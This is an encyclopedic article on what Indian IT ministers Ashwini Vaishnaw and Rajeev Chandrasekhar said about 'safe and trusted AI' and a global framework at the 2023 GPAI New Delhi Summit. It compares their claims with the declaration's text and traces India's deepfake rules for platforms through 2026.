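# Rajeev Chandrasekhar and Ashwini Vaishnaw's statements at the 2023 GPAI New Delhi Summit

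## The summit, the two ministers and the phrase "safe and trusted AI"

India hosted the 2023 New Delhi Summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a meeting on how to develop and govern artificial intelligence (AI), from 12 to 14 December 2023. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state in the same ministry, spoke for India. Vaishnaw said governments largely agreed on wanting "certain guardrails" around AI, and he hoped the summit would turn this into a consensus declaration. Chandrasekhar said GPAI should lead the way to a global understanding of AI's risks and "make safe and trusted AI the norm". He also warned technology companies that India would tighten its rules if they did not act on deepfakes. Both ministers promoted AI's uses in farming and health care.

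### GPAI and India's role in it

GPAI began in 2020 as a forum where governments work with experts from science, industry, trade unions and civil society, mostly on applied projects. India was a founding member, joining on 15 June 2020, according to Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a government page. Membership had grown from 25 in November 2022 to 29 by the New Delhi summit (28 countries and the European Union). *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), a report by the news agency PTI published on Rediff Money, lists all the members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Germany, Brazil, Singapore and Senegal, the only African member. China was not a member, so any framework that GPAI agreed would have left out one of the two largest AI powers.

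GPAI also could not bind its own members. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership carries no legally binding rights or obligations in domestic or international law. The terms also focus the group's work on applying the existing AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". If anyone objects to a proposal, members decide by a two-thirds majority, and the yearly meeting of ministers can issue public statements or recommendations. The strongest sanction is expulsion, also by a two-thirds majority, for a member that departs from the shared principles. Anyone calling for GPAI to write global guardrails was therefore asking it to work outside the focus set by its own terms.

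India was GPAI's Incoming Support Chair at the time of the summit, though many accounts describe it as the chair. Three members share the leadership at a time, and each spends one year as Incoming Support Chair, the next as Lead Chair and a third as Outgoing Support Chair. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers thanked Japan as the 2023 Lead Chair, with India as Incoming Support Chair and France as Outgoing Support Chair, and looked ahead to India as Lead Chair for 2024. Prime Minister Narendra Modi also described the roles correctly when he opened the summit. According to PMINDIA's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), he greeted Japan's representative as the outgoing chair and spoke of India presiding "next year".

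The confusion goes back to the Indian government's own announcement. In November 2022 the IT ministry stated that India would "take over the chair" for 2022–23, which Outlook Business reported in *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022). But the same statement listed Japan as Lead Council Chair and India as Incoming Council Chair. Chandrasekhar still told delegates in Britain in November 2023 that India was acting "in its capacity as the chair", and *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (Jain, 2023) referred to "India's presidency". *AI for All*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, used the more exact "chair in waiting".

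Speaking publicly for all members is mainly the Lead Chair's job, and Japan still held that position in December 2023. As Incoming Support Chair, India's role was to propose the themes that GPAI's experts would take up the following year. Vaishnaw announced before the summit that India would propose AI for sustainable agriculture, and the members adopted it as a new priority.

### The two ministers and when they spoke

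Vaishnaw was a cabinet minister and headed the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), along with railways and communications. Chandrasekhar was a minister of state, the junior rank in an Indian government, and also held junior posts for skill development and for water. The trade site afaqs and the newspaper Mint both called Chandrasekhar the "IT minister" in December 2023, so a remark attributed to the "IT minister" may come from either man. Vaishnaw still held the technology portfolio at India's 2026 AI summit, as *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* reported. Chandrasekhar left the government in June 2024 and became president of the Kerala unit of India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party in 2025.

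Their main statements around the summit, with the kind of source for each, were these:

- **3 November 2023.** Chandrasekhar spoke to reporters in New Delhi after the UK's AI Safety Summit. There is a newspaper report by Mishra and Lele (2023), in *Hopeful of global AI safety rules in 6-8 months*, and an agency report from IANS in DT Next's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*.
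- **Late November, exact day unclear.** Vaishnaw discussed deepfakes in an interview with the news site Moneycontrol. Storyboard18's *Deepfakes pose a big threat to democracy and social institutions* relayed parts of it.
- **4 December (issue date).** The magazine India Today ran an interview with Chandrasekhar by Chengappa (2023), in *We've warned platforms of prosecution for deepfakes*.
- **8 December.** Chandrasekhar gave a written answer to the upper house of parliament, an official record: the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Potential Dangers Posed by AI Tools* (2023).
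- **11 December.** Vaishnaw briefed the press on the summit. Two agency reports cover it, PTI's in Rediff Money's *GPAI Summit in India* (2023) and IANS's in Lokmat Times' *GPAI Summit* (2023).
- **12 December.** Both ministers spoke at the opening session. The sources are an official summary, which survives in India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), and an IANS report in Lokmat Times' *Global AI conclave* (2023).
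- **13 December.** Chandrasekhar joined British and Japanese ministers for a public talk on "Safe & Trusted" AI, which the official summary covers, and announced the declaration at a press briefing, which PTI and Jain reported.
- **14 December (issue date).** Mint published an interview with Chandrasekhar by Das (2023), in *Advisory on deepfakes soon*. afaqs' *IT Minister announces deepfake advisory for tech firms* reproduced a longer quotation from it.

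The record of Vaishnaw's statements is much thinner, consisting of a few quoted sentences from the 11 December briefing, an official paraphrase of his opening speech and the Moneycontrol interview. According to the paraphrase, the speech covered services in Indian languages, personalised teaching, AI diagnostics and precision farming, but not regulation. GPAI's *Agenda* (2023) lists a "fireside chat" with an unnamed minister on each of the three days, and the official account of the closing ceremony mentions no minister. Most of what is described as "India's position" at the summit is therefore the wording of Chandrasekhar, the junior minister.

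The agency reports also need careful reading. PTI quoted Vaishnaw as saying of the declaration that "we hope that we will be able to arrive at some consensus". IANS left out "we hope that" and reported that India was "confident". In the same article, IANS reprinted remarks that Chandrasekhar had made on 3 November but did not date them, so they read like comments on the eve of the summit.

### Where the phrase came from

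"Safe and trusted" described the internet before Indian ministers applied it to AI. MeitY's standard wording is that the Indian internet should be "open, safe, trusted and accountable". Chandrasekhar opened the parliamentary answer of 8 December with this wording, although the question was about the dangers of AI tools, and then listed the duties that social media companies already had. On 3 November, IANS paraphrased Chandrasekhar as saying that the government had begun to set out these principles about two years earlier.

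Chandrasekhar had taken the idea to GPAI in November 2022, speaking by video link to its summit in Tokyo. Indian Bureaucracy's *India takes over as Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI*, which appears to reproduce the ministry's release, paraphrases him as saying that "openness, safety and trust and accountability" set the boundaries for India's new internet laws. It also quotes a promise of "adequate guardrails to prevent misuse and user harm". According to ThePrint's *India calls on global AI group members to come up with framework*, a report by the news agency ANI, he used the closing session on 22 November to urge members to consider common rules on safety, trust and data handling for both the internet and AI. The same day, GPAI's council approved the terms of reference that steered it away from making norms.

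A year later, on 1 November 2023, Chandrasekhar gave the fullest version of the argument at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), an ANI report published by ThePrint, quotes the speech at length. Drawing on the experience of social media, he said governments had learned over 10 to 15 years that "by allowing innovation to get ahead of regulation" they had opened themselves to toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation, and that they should not repeat this with AI. He called for a new regime that would make platforms answer for harm to users, "whether it is caused by AI or the broader larger internet". The next day he summarised this as "safety & trust for users, and accountability for platforms", according to IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal.

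On 3 November Chandrasekhar still spoke of "safe and trusted platforms". By the New Delhi briefing on 13 December, the phrase was "safe and trusted AI". The members' declaration uses the more common international wording, "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but the Indian phrase remained in use in India. In 2024 "safe and trusted AI" was one of the seven pillars of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for AI computing, data and startups, according to GPAI's report on that year's summit (2024). It was also the name of a working group for India's 2026 AI summit, according to CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025).

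### What it covers and what it leaves open

Whenever Chandrasekhar explained the phrase, he spoke of harm to users and legal liability for platforms. He defined harm broadly, and in Mishra and Lele's paraphrase it included disruption to the workforce, loss of privacy, non-criminal harms and the weaponisation of AI. On liability, Chandrasekhar (2024) wrote in *Hon'able Minister of State Shri. Rajeev Chandrasekhar on governing AI*, a signed article of 15 January, that India wanted AI used in ways that ensure "platforms are legally accountable for its safety and trust". He had put it more bluntly at a conference in Bengaluru in December, saying that platforms "have to be accountable under law to deliver safety", according to Storyboard18's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar, MoS IT, cautions against creating a narrative that demonises AI*.

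In the December answer to parliament, Chandrasekhar explained how that accountability works in practice. MeitY had sent advisories to the large platforms about their duties under the IT Rules of 2021, and a platform that neglected those duties would lose its safe harbour and could face prosecution. An advisory is a notice in which the ministry tells companies how to comply with existing law, though lawyers dispute whether it has any legal force of its own. Safe harbour is the exemption from liability for other people's content that section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 gives to intermediaries that meet its conditions. An intermediary is a service that carries or hosts that content, such as a social media platform.

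This works fairly well for a deepfake on a social network. It is much less clear which other systems the phrase was meant to cover. Chandrasekhar spoke at various times of platforms, of "innovators" and, in Mishra and Lele's paraphrase, of bad actors who build "unsafe and untrusted models". Safe harbour concerns content that somebody else has posted, so it does not obviously fit a company whose own model writes the answer, or a developer who releases a model for others to run. "User harm" also fits some of the listed dangers awkwardly. A worker who loses a job to AI may not be a user of it, and the same is true of people harmed by the biological and cyber risks on the Bletchley agenda.

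Neither minister gave a test for when a system counts as safe or trusted. Modi offered the most specific ideas at the summit, mostly as questions: how much testing a tool should have before release, whether a software watermark could mark AI-generated material, and whether an audit could sort tools into red, yellow and green. A panel that included Chandrasekhar proposed a sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out new systems, on 13 December, but the official summary does not specify who would run it.

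Neither minister named a body that would examine an AI model before its release. India already had some checks on unlawful content, since users could complain, courts and government agencies could order a removal, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) monitored whether platforms complied. MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), another answer by Chandrasekhar to parliament, describes these channels in detail. They apply mostly after something harmful is already online.

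## Calls for a global framework, and what GPAI members agreed

Mishra and Lele quoted two timelines that Chandrasekhar gave for the global framework at his press meeting of 3 November 2023. Asked when countries would reach agreement, he answered, "We should in the next three to six months agree on the framework," which meant between early February and early May 2024. He also hoped to have the framework "in place" within six to eight months, by the next AI safety summit, which he expected South Korea to host in April or May. LatestLY's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) quoted a firmer statement from the same meeting: "we will have the global framework in place". He argued that AI was not slowing down and that ministers debating for three years was "certainly not the Indian approach".

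The plan involved two separate forums. GPAI members would discuss the framework in New Delhi in December, and governments would complete it by the Korean summit. That summit belonged to the series Britain had begun at Bletchley, which had its own list of participants and was outside GPAI's authority. Firstpost's *GPAI 2023* (2023) later conflated the two forums, reporting that Chandrasekhar wanted detailed regulations ready by the time "GPAI countries" met in Korea.

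### The calls made in New Delhi

Vaishnaw was more cautious at the pre-summit briefing on 11 December. He said the world's thinking on AI was "converging", with "more or less convergence" on how to treat it, but the press reports of the briefing don't mention him giving a date for a framework. According to *India seeks consensus in GPAI Summit talks* (Das, 2023), India was negotiating the declaration with guest countries as well as members. Vaishnaw expected its regulatory parts to be "in line with past agreements and declarations". That suggests the text would restate existing principles, a much smaller aim than creating new global rules.

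The convergence he described was also fairly limited, since governments could all want guardrails and still disagree about whether to write them into law. When a reporter raised the European Union's proposed AI law, Vaishnaw replied that India wanted "a balance between regulation and innovation", The Tribune reported. The Indian online-safety organisation CyberPeace noted in *Unanimous Adoption of New Delhi Declaration on AI* that Britain preferred to regulate as little as possible.

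Vaishnaw made two concrete proposals, which had little to do with guardrails. He proposed using AI in sustainable agriculture and creating a shared structure for AI modelled on India's digital public infrastructure (DPI), the common systems on which Indian companies and public agencies build their own services. Rediff Money's examples of DPI were Aadhaar (identity numbers), UPI (instant payments) and ONDC (a network for online commerce). The Tribune described the AI version as a common platform that several countries could use.

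Modi made the broadest call when he opened the summit on 12 December. In PMINDIA's official English text, he compared the task to existing international "agreements and protocols" and asked countries to create "a global framework for the ethical use of AI", including protocols for testing and deploying high-risk and "frontier" tools (the most capable AI systems). His proposal went further than anything either minister said that week because it named something the framework would regulate. Modi also said "we have to complete the global framework within a given time limit", but did not propose a deadline.

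On 13 December, Chandrasekhar said that India would work with GPAI on a global framework, "which will then be reflected in hopefully harmonised national law", according to ANI's *MoS Rajeev Chandrashekhar advocates global collaboration on AI regulation at GPAI summit* (2023). Under this plan, countries would agree on the principles together, and each would then pass its own laws. He could only hope these laws would be harmonised, since GPAI could not bind its members.

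### Whether a borderless internet needs common rules

Chandrasekhar justified a global framework by saying, "The Internet is without boundaries and geographies." Firstpost quoted a fuller version, in which he argued that nobody online can be kept away from AI's effects, so everyone gains if new users have safe AI "rather than bad actors".

AI systems do cross borders. A company can run a service in one country and reach users in a hundred others, and once a developer has released a model for download, no single government can recall it. It is less clear how countries should respond, because they have at least three ways to deal with systems built elsewhere. They can apply their own law to any company that serves their residents, as India already did with foreign social media platforms. They can keep different rules but make them compatible, so that a company can follow both and regulators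 can accept each other's test results. Or they can adopt the same rules.

According to CyberPeace, Markham Erickson of Google asked for the second of these, hoping that India's rules would be "interoperable" with those of other countries, for the benefit of India's small and medium-sized businesses. Google would benefit too, since it sells the same products in many markets. But the point about small businesses still holds, because they are the least able to afford separate compliance work for each country.

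The case for common rules is stronger where one lax country can undo the efforts of all the others. If a developer can release a dangerous model from a country with no testing requirement, strict testing elsewhere protects nobody from it. Common rules would therefore need to cover nearly every country that builds such models, which GPAI could not do without China. The case is weaker for deepfakes and job losses, because countries have different laws on speech, elections and employment. Compatible duties, such as labels that platforms everywhere can read, would solve much of the cross-border problem. Events since then fit this division fairly well. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes AI standards splitting between rival blocs while the major powers begin to agree on the most catastrophic risks.

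Policy researchers were also losing interest in a single global arrangement. The Carnegie Endowment (March 2024) observed that the search for one institutional solution had faded and that many people now expected several overlapping institutions. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature" and says decentralised work best suits a technology that is changing so quickly.

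These objections only partly apply to Chandrasekhar. Firstpost reported that he wanted a "vast majority" of countries to agree on minimum terms for openness, safety and transparency, which would make it easier to deal with those that refused. He was not asking for a world AI regulator, and national laws could still differ above such a minimum. His position was closer to compatible rules than the phrase "harmonised national law" suggests, although he did not say what the minimum would be.

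### The briefing and the text

The ministers met for about four and a half hours on 13 December and adopted the declaration unanimously. Chandrasekhar then presented it at a press briefing, and some coverage relied entirely on his account. Jain reported in Deccan Herald that the text was not yet public and that the newspaper could not obtain it. Other outlets had the text, and The Assam Tribune's *GPAI member countries adopt New Delhi declaration on AI, its responsible use* (2023) quoted long passages from it the same day.

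The declaration has 14 short paragraphs. The table compares it with what Chandrasekhar told reporters.

| Chandrasekhar on 13 December | The 2023 Ministerial Declaration |
|---|---|
| GPAI will be "at the front and centre of shaping the future of AI" | Paragraph 13: members want GPAI to be a "nodal initiative that plays a key role in global cooperation" |
| Partner countries will create AI applications in health care, agriculture and other areas | Paragraph 9: agriculture becomes a new priority. No paragraph mentions health care |
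| GPAI will include countries of the Global South and share AI's benefits with them | Paragraphs 7, 8 and 14: wider access to AI resources, help for low and middle-income countries, and a more diverse membership |
| A global framework will lead to "hopefully harmonised national law" | Paragraph 3: members will work "within our respective jurisdictions" |
| Members will set principles and guardrails in the next few months (reporters' paraphrase) | No paragraph contains a timetable or the word "guardrails" |

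Paragraph 3 is the only one that deals directly with national regulation. Members affirmed that they would keep working at home to advance "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", including, "as appropriate", by developing regulations, policies, standards and "other initiatives". A government could therefore meet this commitment with a voluntary code and no new law. The Assam Tribune kept the words "as appropriate", but PTI's account in Rediff Money left them out, which made the commitment to regulate look firmer than it was.

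The members came closest to a global framework in paragraph 8, where they supported collaboratively developing "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms", along with skills, infrastructure and policies. They did not decide who would write these or by when. In paragraph 2 they repeated their commitment to the existing OECD principles, and in paragraph 12 they described the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the Bletchley Declaration and the G20's New Delhi declaration as steps towards working together. Paragraph 6 lists the risks that concerned them, from disinformation to unemployment, but emphasises GPAI's usual response, applied projects. In the other paragraphs they mostly thanked people or dealt with GPAI's experts and publicity.

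India did much better with its practical proposals. In paragraph 7, members supported its plan, as Lead Chair for 2024, to back projects that widen access to computing power, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. This is close to the shared infrastructure Vaishnaw had proposed, although the paragraph does not mention DPI or set up a common platform. It also requires the projects to respect intellectual property and data protection law. Paragraph 9 adopts agriculture and covers it in more detail than any other subject, including soil quality and the inclusion of farm-supply workers.

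The "global governance framework" in the headlines was PTI's wording. The agency's opening sentence stated that members had pledged to "create a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI". Another version of its report, Rediff Money's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), has "drive" instead of "create". The remark PTI quoted from Chandrasekhar was milder. He said GPAI should play an important role in establishing "a global understanding" of how to deal with AI's risks.

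He may still have encouraged the stronger reading. Sarkar Daily's *The New Delhi Declaration is unanimously adopted* paraphrases him as saying that members had agreed to use GPAI to establish a worldwide framework on trust and safety. If the paraphrase is accurate, he described an agreement that is not in the declaration.

### The task force, the mid-term sitting and the "Governance Summit"

The press reported three follow-up steps. Jain wrote that a "task force or smaller grouping" would draw up principles and guardrails over the next few months, and that a mid-term GPAI meeting might then discuss them. PTI also mentioned the possible mid-term meeting. Hams Live's *GPAI summit unanimously adopts New Delhi declaration* reported that Chandrasekhar had announced an Indian proposal to host a "GPAI Governance Summit", which would finalise a common minimum framework. Sarkar Daily attributed the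 same offer to him, and CyberPeace gave six months as the target.

None of the three steps appears in the declaration or among the ten "major outcomes" in the official summary that India Education Diary reproduced. Those outcomes include Modi's call for a global framework, but that does not show that members agreed to one. The summary's only similar deadline comes from a panel on AI regulation with speakers from the UN, the OECD, Google and Microsoft, where participants spoke of an urgent need to regulate AI "within the next six months". The evidence for the three steps therefore consists of press reports of what Chandrasekhar said or proposed.

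GPAI's ministers did hold a mid-year meeting, in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, eight months after Chandrasekhar's first forecast. Jitin Prasada, the new minister of state for IT, chaired it. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said in GPAI's report on the event that a mid-year AI summit in India was "not a usual occurrence". There was also a smaller group, the "Small Working Group for Future of GPAI", but it dealt with how to organise GPAI itself. According to the Indian government's release, the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024), the members reached consensus on that question. The release does not mention guardrails or a common minimum framework.

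### What followed in 2024

The AI Seoul Summit, which Chandrasekhar had treated as the deadline, took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments adopted several texts there, but India joined only some of the work. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union supported cooperation on the science of AI safety in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). India was not among them, though the group included non-Western countries such as Japan, South Korea and Singapore. India was also outside the international network of AI safety institutes that the same governments agreed to launch.

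India did sign the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), along with 26 other countries and the EU, but not China. This was the Seoul text closest to what Modi had asked for. According to Lele and Pradhan's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2026), the signatories committed to developing shared thresholds for when a model would pose "severe risks" without adequate safeguards. But the statement is political, not legally binding, and it left the thresholds to be set later. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit*, judged that it "lacked specificity".

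The UN came closer to a worldwide agreement within Chandrasekhar's time frame. In March 2024 its General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. Lele and Pradhan report that it had 125 co-sponsors, passed by consensus and had no immediate binding effect. The resolution gave supporters of a global framework a statement of aims shared by nearly every government, but it did not come from GPAI and set no rules that a company or regulator could apply.

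In the *2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration* (2024), GPAI's ministers instead announced an "integrated partnership" with the OECD. It brought together all OECD and GPAI members, 44 countries, on an equal footing and merged the two bodies' expert groups. The OECD's existing AI principles would remain the basis. Only seven months earlier, the same ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". But according to CyberPeace, the French minister Jean-Noël Barrot had already talked to reporters in December 2023 about combining GPAI's work with the OECD's capabilities.

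Equal footing was a gain for countries outside the OECD, such as India, because they would have the same say in decisions as the OECD's members. But it did not produce the global framework. In the July summit report, Vaishnaw still described the framework as a future task, writing that the solution to AI's risks "must come through a global thought process".

### The 2026 declaration

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and, this time, China among the endorsers. The declaration's coverage was far closer to global than that of GPAI, which had 29 members.

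The commitments were weak. The declaration's text, as reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". A charter on spreading access to AI resources, one of the summit's main products, was also voluntary. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) described the declaration as a bold start with "gaping silences".

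The politics had also changed since Vaishnaw spoke of convergence. The US official Michael Kratsios told a session at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", ThePrint reported, but the United States still endorsed the declaration. It could do so because the text did not require any global governance, which suggests that broad membership depended on leaving such requirements out.

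GPAI's council met alongside the summit on 20 February. GPAI (2026) recorded its priorities as tracking national policies, collecting data on computing power, improving a voluntary reporting system for AI developers and building a policy toolkit. The agenda did not include a common set of rules. Members also planned to study AI's effects on agriculture, so Vaishnaw's modest proposal of December 2023 was still on the agenda more than two years later.

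### China, enforcement and the influence of non-binding texts

Lele and Pradhan, who write for an Indian defence think tank, argue that leaving out China narrowed the reach of any norms GPAI developed, and that GPAI had no mechanism to hold members accountable for carrying out its projects. They see the same lack of accountability in most international AI agreements, which are "soft law", meaning shared principles without legal force.

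Vaishnaw mentioned China's absence on 11 December, and Chandrasekhar's idea of having a large majority of countries agree first was partly a response to it. This approach is reasonable for trade or product standards, where outsiders have to meet the majority's terms to sell in its markets. It offers less protection against a dangerous model from a country that stays outside.

On enforcement, Vaishnaw told reporters that international forums try to produce a document or policy direction "which then becomes the way people start thinking", and he gave the G20's New Delhi declaration as an example. There is some evidence for this. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, the G20 endorsed similar ones the same year, and GPAI then built its work on them. Lele and Pradhan describe much of this history, but add that most countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific do not adhere to the OECD's principles.

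The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" spread in a similar way. It appeared in the title of a US executive order in October 2023, then in GPAI's declaration that December, and in the UN resolution and the Seoul Ministerial Statement the following year. GPAI helped spread the phrase but did not originate it. President Trump rescinded the US order in January 2025, but GPAI's members were still using the phrase in February 2026.

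## Deepfakes and the threat of tighter rules for platforms

In the Mint interview of 14 December 2023, Chandrasekhar said India had no separate regulation for deepfakes because Rule 3(1)(b)(v) of the IT Rules already covered them. afaqs quoted him as saying that the government was now seeking "100% enforcement by the platforms" and would send technology companies an advisory as soon as the summit ended. If the companies still did not comply, it would amend the rules to make them "even tighter" wherever they were ambiguous. Das reported in the Mint article that the government was not then considering a separate regulation. Three weeks earlier, Vaishnaw had promised to start drafting one that day.

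### From the Mandanna video to the interview

In early November 2023, a deepfake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna went viral. Similar videos of Katrina Kaif, Kajol and Alia Bhatt followed, according to Mondaq's legal newsletter *TechTicker Issue 51* (2023). The newsletter also mentions a supposed deepfake of Prime Minister Modi that was not one. Delhi police arrested four people over the Mandanna video, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms*. On 17 November, Modi warned journalists about the technology, and both IT ministers called in the platforms the following week.

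Vaishnaw's meeting came first, on 23 November. "We will start drafting regulation today itself," he told reporters afterwards, adding that new regulations would be ready "within a short time". Firstpost's *A new threat to democracy* (2023) also quotes him as saying this could mean "amending existing framework or bringing new rules, or new law", which many headlines left out. The ministry's own statement, reproduced in India Education Diary's *Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Engages Stakeholders on Deepfake Concerns* (2023), was more careful. The ministry said it would begin "assessing and drafting necessary regulations" and ask the public for comments. It also said that government, companies and academics would agree within ten days on measures for detecting deepfakes, preventing their spread, handling complaints and raising awareness.

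Chandrasekhar met the platforms on 24 November and relied entirely on existing rules. He gave them seven days to align their terms of use with those rules and declared "zero tolerance" for violations from that day, according to Outlook Business' *Govt To Enable Citizens To File FIR Against Social Media Firms*. The ministry would build a site where users could report violations, and would help them file a first information report (FIR), the document that opens a police investigation in India. The police would first register the case against the platform, then move it to whoever had posted the content if the platform disclosed where it came from. ThePrint reported that the government would also appoint a "rules officer" to check compliance, and quoted Chandrasekhar as saying the platforms all agreed that existing law was adequate for deepfakes.

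The two ministers held similar positions on substance. Vaishnaw's options included amending the existing framework, which Chandrasekhar later threatened to do. By the end of November, Vaishnaw was telling Moneycontrol that the government had yet to decide between new rules and changes to the old ones, Storyboard18 reported. Chandrasekhar was not opposed to new law either. Introducing India Today's interview with him in the issue dated 4 December, Chengappa mentioned changes in the law that were "on the anvil".

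Vaishnaw promised regulation soon and without conditions, whereas Chandrasekhar threatened it if platforms ignored an advisory. A company that had heard Vaishnaw in November would have expected a draft within weeks, but by mid-December it could reasonably conclude that good behaviour might avert one. The government had retreated from promising regulation to warning of it, and neither minister publicly explained why. The ministry's statement of 23 November does leave room to read the two positions as steps in one plan, with enforcement first and amendment later.

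### What the IT Rules already required

Chandrasekhar set out the law most fully in his parliamentary answer of 9 February 2024. Rule 3(1)(b) lists the kinds of content that platforms must tell their users not to post, including obscenity, threats to public order, misinformation and impersonation. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology counted eleven kinds in that answer, although Chandrasekhar had spoken of "12 no-go areas" in the Mint interview and ThePrint's report of the November meeting also gave twelve.

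The rule has no separate category for deepfakes. The answer treats them as "another form of misinformation powered by AI", so they fall under clause (v) on misinformation or clause (vi) on impersonation. This classification is adequate for a faked speech or a fraudulent advertisement, but it fits less well with a video that nobody would believe or one whose subject has agreed to it.

A platform's deadline to act depended on who contacted it and why. The table shows the deadlines for a platform that learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday of a deepfake in which a well-known actress recommends a loan app. It covers the rules at the time of the summit and the version in force since 20 February 2026, which appears in MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*.

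| What the platform receives | Deadline in December 2023 | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint from the actress or her representative | 9 a.m. Tuesday (24 hours) | 11 a.m. Monday (2 hours) |
| A court order or government notice | 9 p.m. Tuesday (36 hours) | Noon Monday (3 hours) |
| A stranger's complaint that the video is misinformation | 9 a.m. Thursday (72 hours) | 9 p.m. Tuesday (36 hours) |

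The 24-hour limit applied to anything that appeared to be nudity, sexual content, impersonation or "artificially morphed images". The platform did not have to establish who had made the video or whether it was defamatory. The parliamentary answer is slightly confusing because it also mentions complaints by an impersonated person under the 36-hour rule, so a cautious platform would have worked to the shorter limit.

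If the police asked for help identifying the uploader, the platform had 72 hours to hand over the information it held. If the platform rejected the actress's complaint, she could appeal online to a Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed body that reviews platforms' decisions.

The answer gives section 469 of the Indian Penal Code, on forgery meant to harm a person's reputation, as one example of a charge a platform could face if it lost its safe harbour by failing in these duties. Even without the exemption, a prosecutor would have to prove the offence, including any intent it required, against a company that had hosted the video but not made it. The threat was serious for a large platform mainly because it would face such cases over its users' posts without its usual defence.

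### Hosts and model builders

These duties also apply to the company whose model generated the video only if it counts as an "intermediary". Indian law applies that term to anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records on behalf of another person, or provides a service related to those records. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* lists telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, payment sites and marketplaces among the examples. A social network clearly qualifies. An AI company could argue that its model produces new material rather than carrying someone else's, but a court might decide that it provides a service related to the user's records. Chandrasekhar did not settle the point in his answer to parliament.

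A freely downloadable model is even harder to regulate. Someone can run it on a home computer, make the video of the actress without using any online service, and then post it. The platform has to remove the copy it hosts, and the police can pursue the uploader, but the model's developer has no duty at any stage.

The 2026 rules closed part of this gap. According to *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a note from the Indian data-security industry body DSCI, they also cover intermediaries that offer tools for creating synthetic content and require them to label the output prominently. A commercial image generator that counts as an intermediary must therefore label images when it creates them, but the rules still impose no such duty on someone who generates images on a home computer.

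### The advisory and the two years after it

The ministry issued its advisory on 26 December 2023, twelve days after the summit. Platforms had to explain in clear language what content was prohibited when a user registered, at every login and whenever the user uploaded something. They had to warn users about criminal penalties, let them report content inside the app, and identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. The ministry also told platforms not to permit advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. Platforms that did not comply would lose safe harbour, as the IT Rules already provided.

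The advisory restated existing duties and added some detail on how to perform them. Mishra's *MeitY issues advisory to curb deepfakes & misinformation on social media* quotes Chandrasekhar describing it as incorporating the "agreed to" procedures from his meetings. The seven-day deadline set on 24 November had run out at the start of December. In the Mint interview two weeks later, Chandrasekhar complained that platforms "should have done by now, but have not" what he had asked, and the consequence was another notice.

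Chandrasekhar repeated the threat on the day of the advisory, saying the ministry would watch compliance "in the coming weeks" and follow up with amendments "if and when required". By then Vaishnaw's draft was overdue. JURIST noted at the end of December that the government had presented no concrete draft and that the ministry had not shared the full advisory with the public. This made it hard for outsiders to check whether platforms were complying. Chandrasekhar still told reporters that companies would have to follow "very clear and explicit rules" on deepfakes, according to Verdict.

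The government next studied deepfakes further. A parliamentary reply of 6 December 2024 in the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, mentions a committee on deepfakes with members from universities, industry and government (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The government also told the Delhi High Court about its committees and described FakeCheck, a detection tool it had given to selected law enforcement agencies for testing. Apart from a March 2024 advisory on AI models, platforms were still working under the rules Chandrasekhar had called sufficient.

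The ministry published draft amendments on what it called "synthetically generated information" on 22 October 2025, 22 months after the interview, and asked for comments by 6 November. Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns* (2025) describes the main duty on the largest platforms, which would have to ask users to declare whether an upload was synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label synthetic uploads. The draft text, reproduced as MeitY's *India's New IT Rules 2025* (2025), required the checks to be "reasonable and proportionate".

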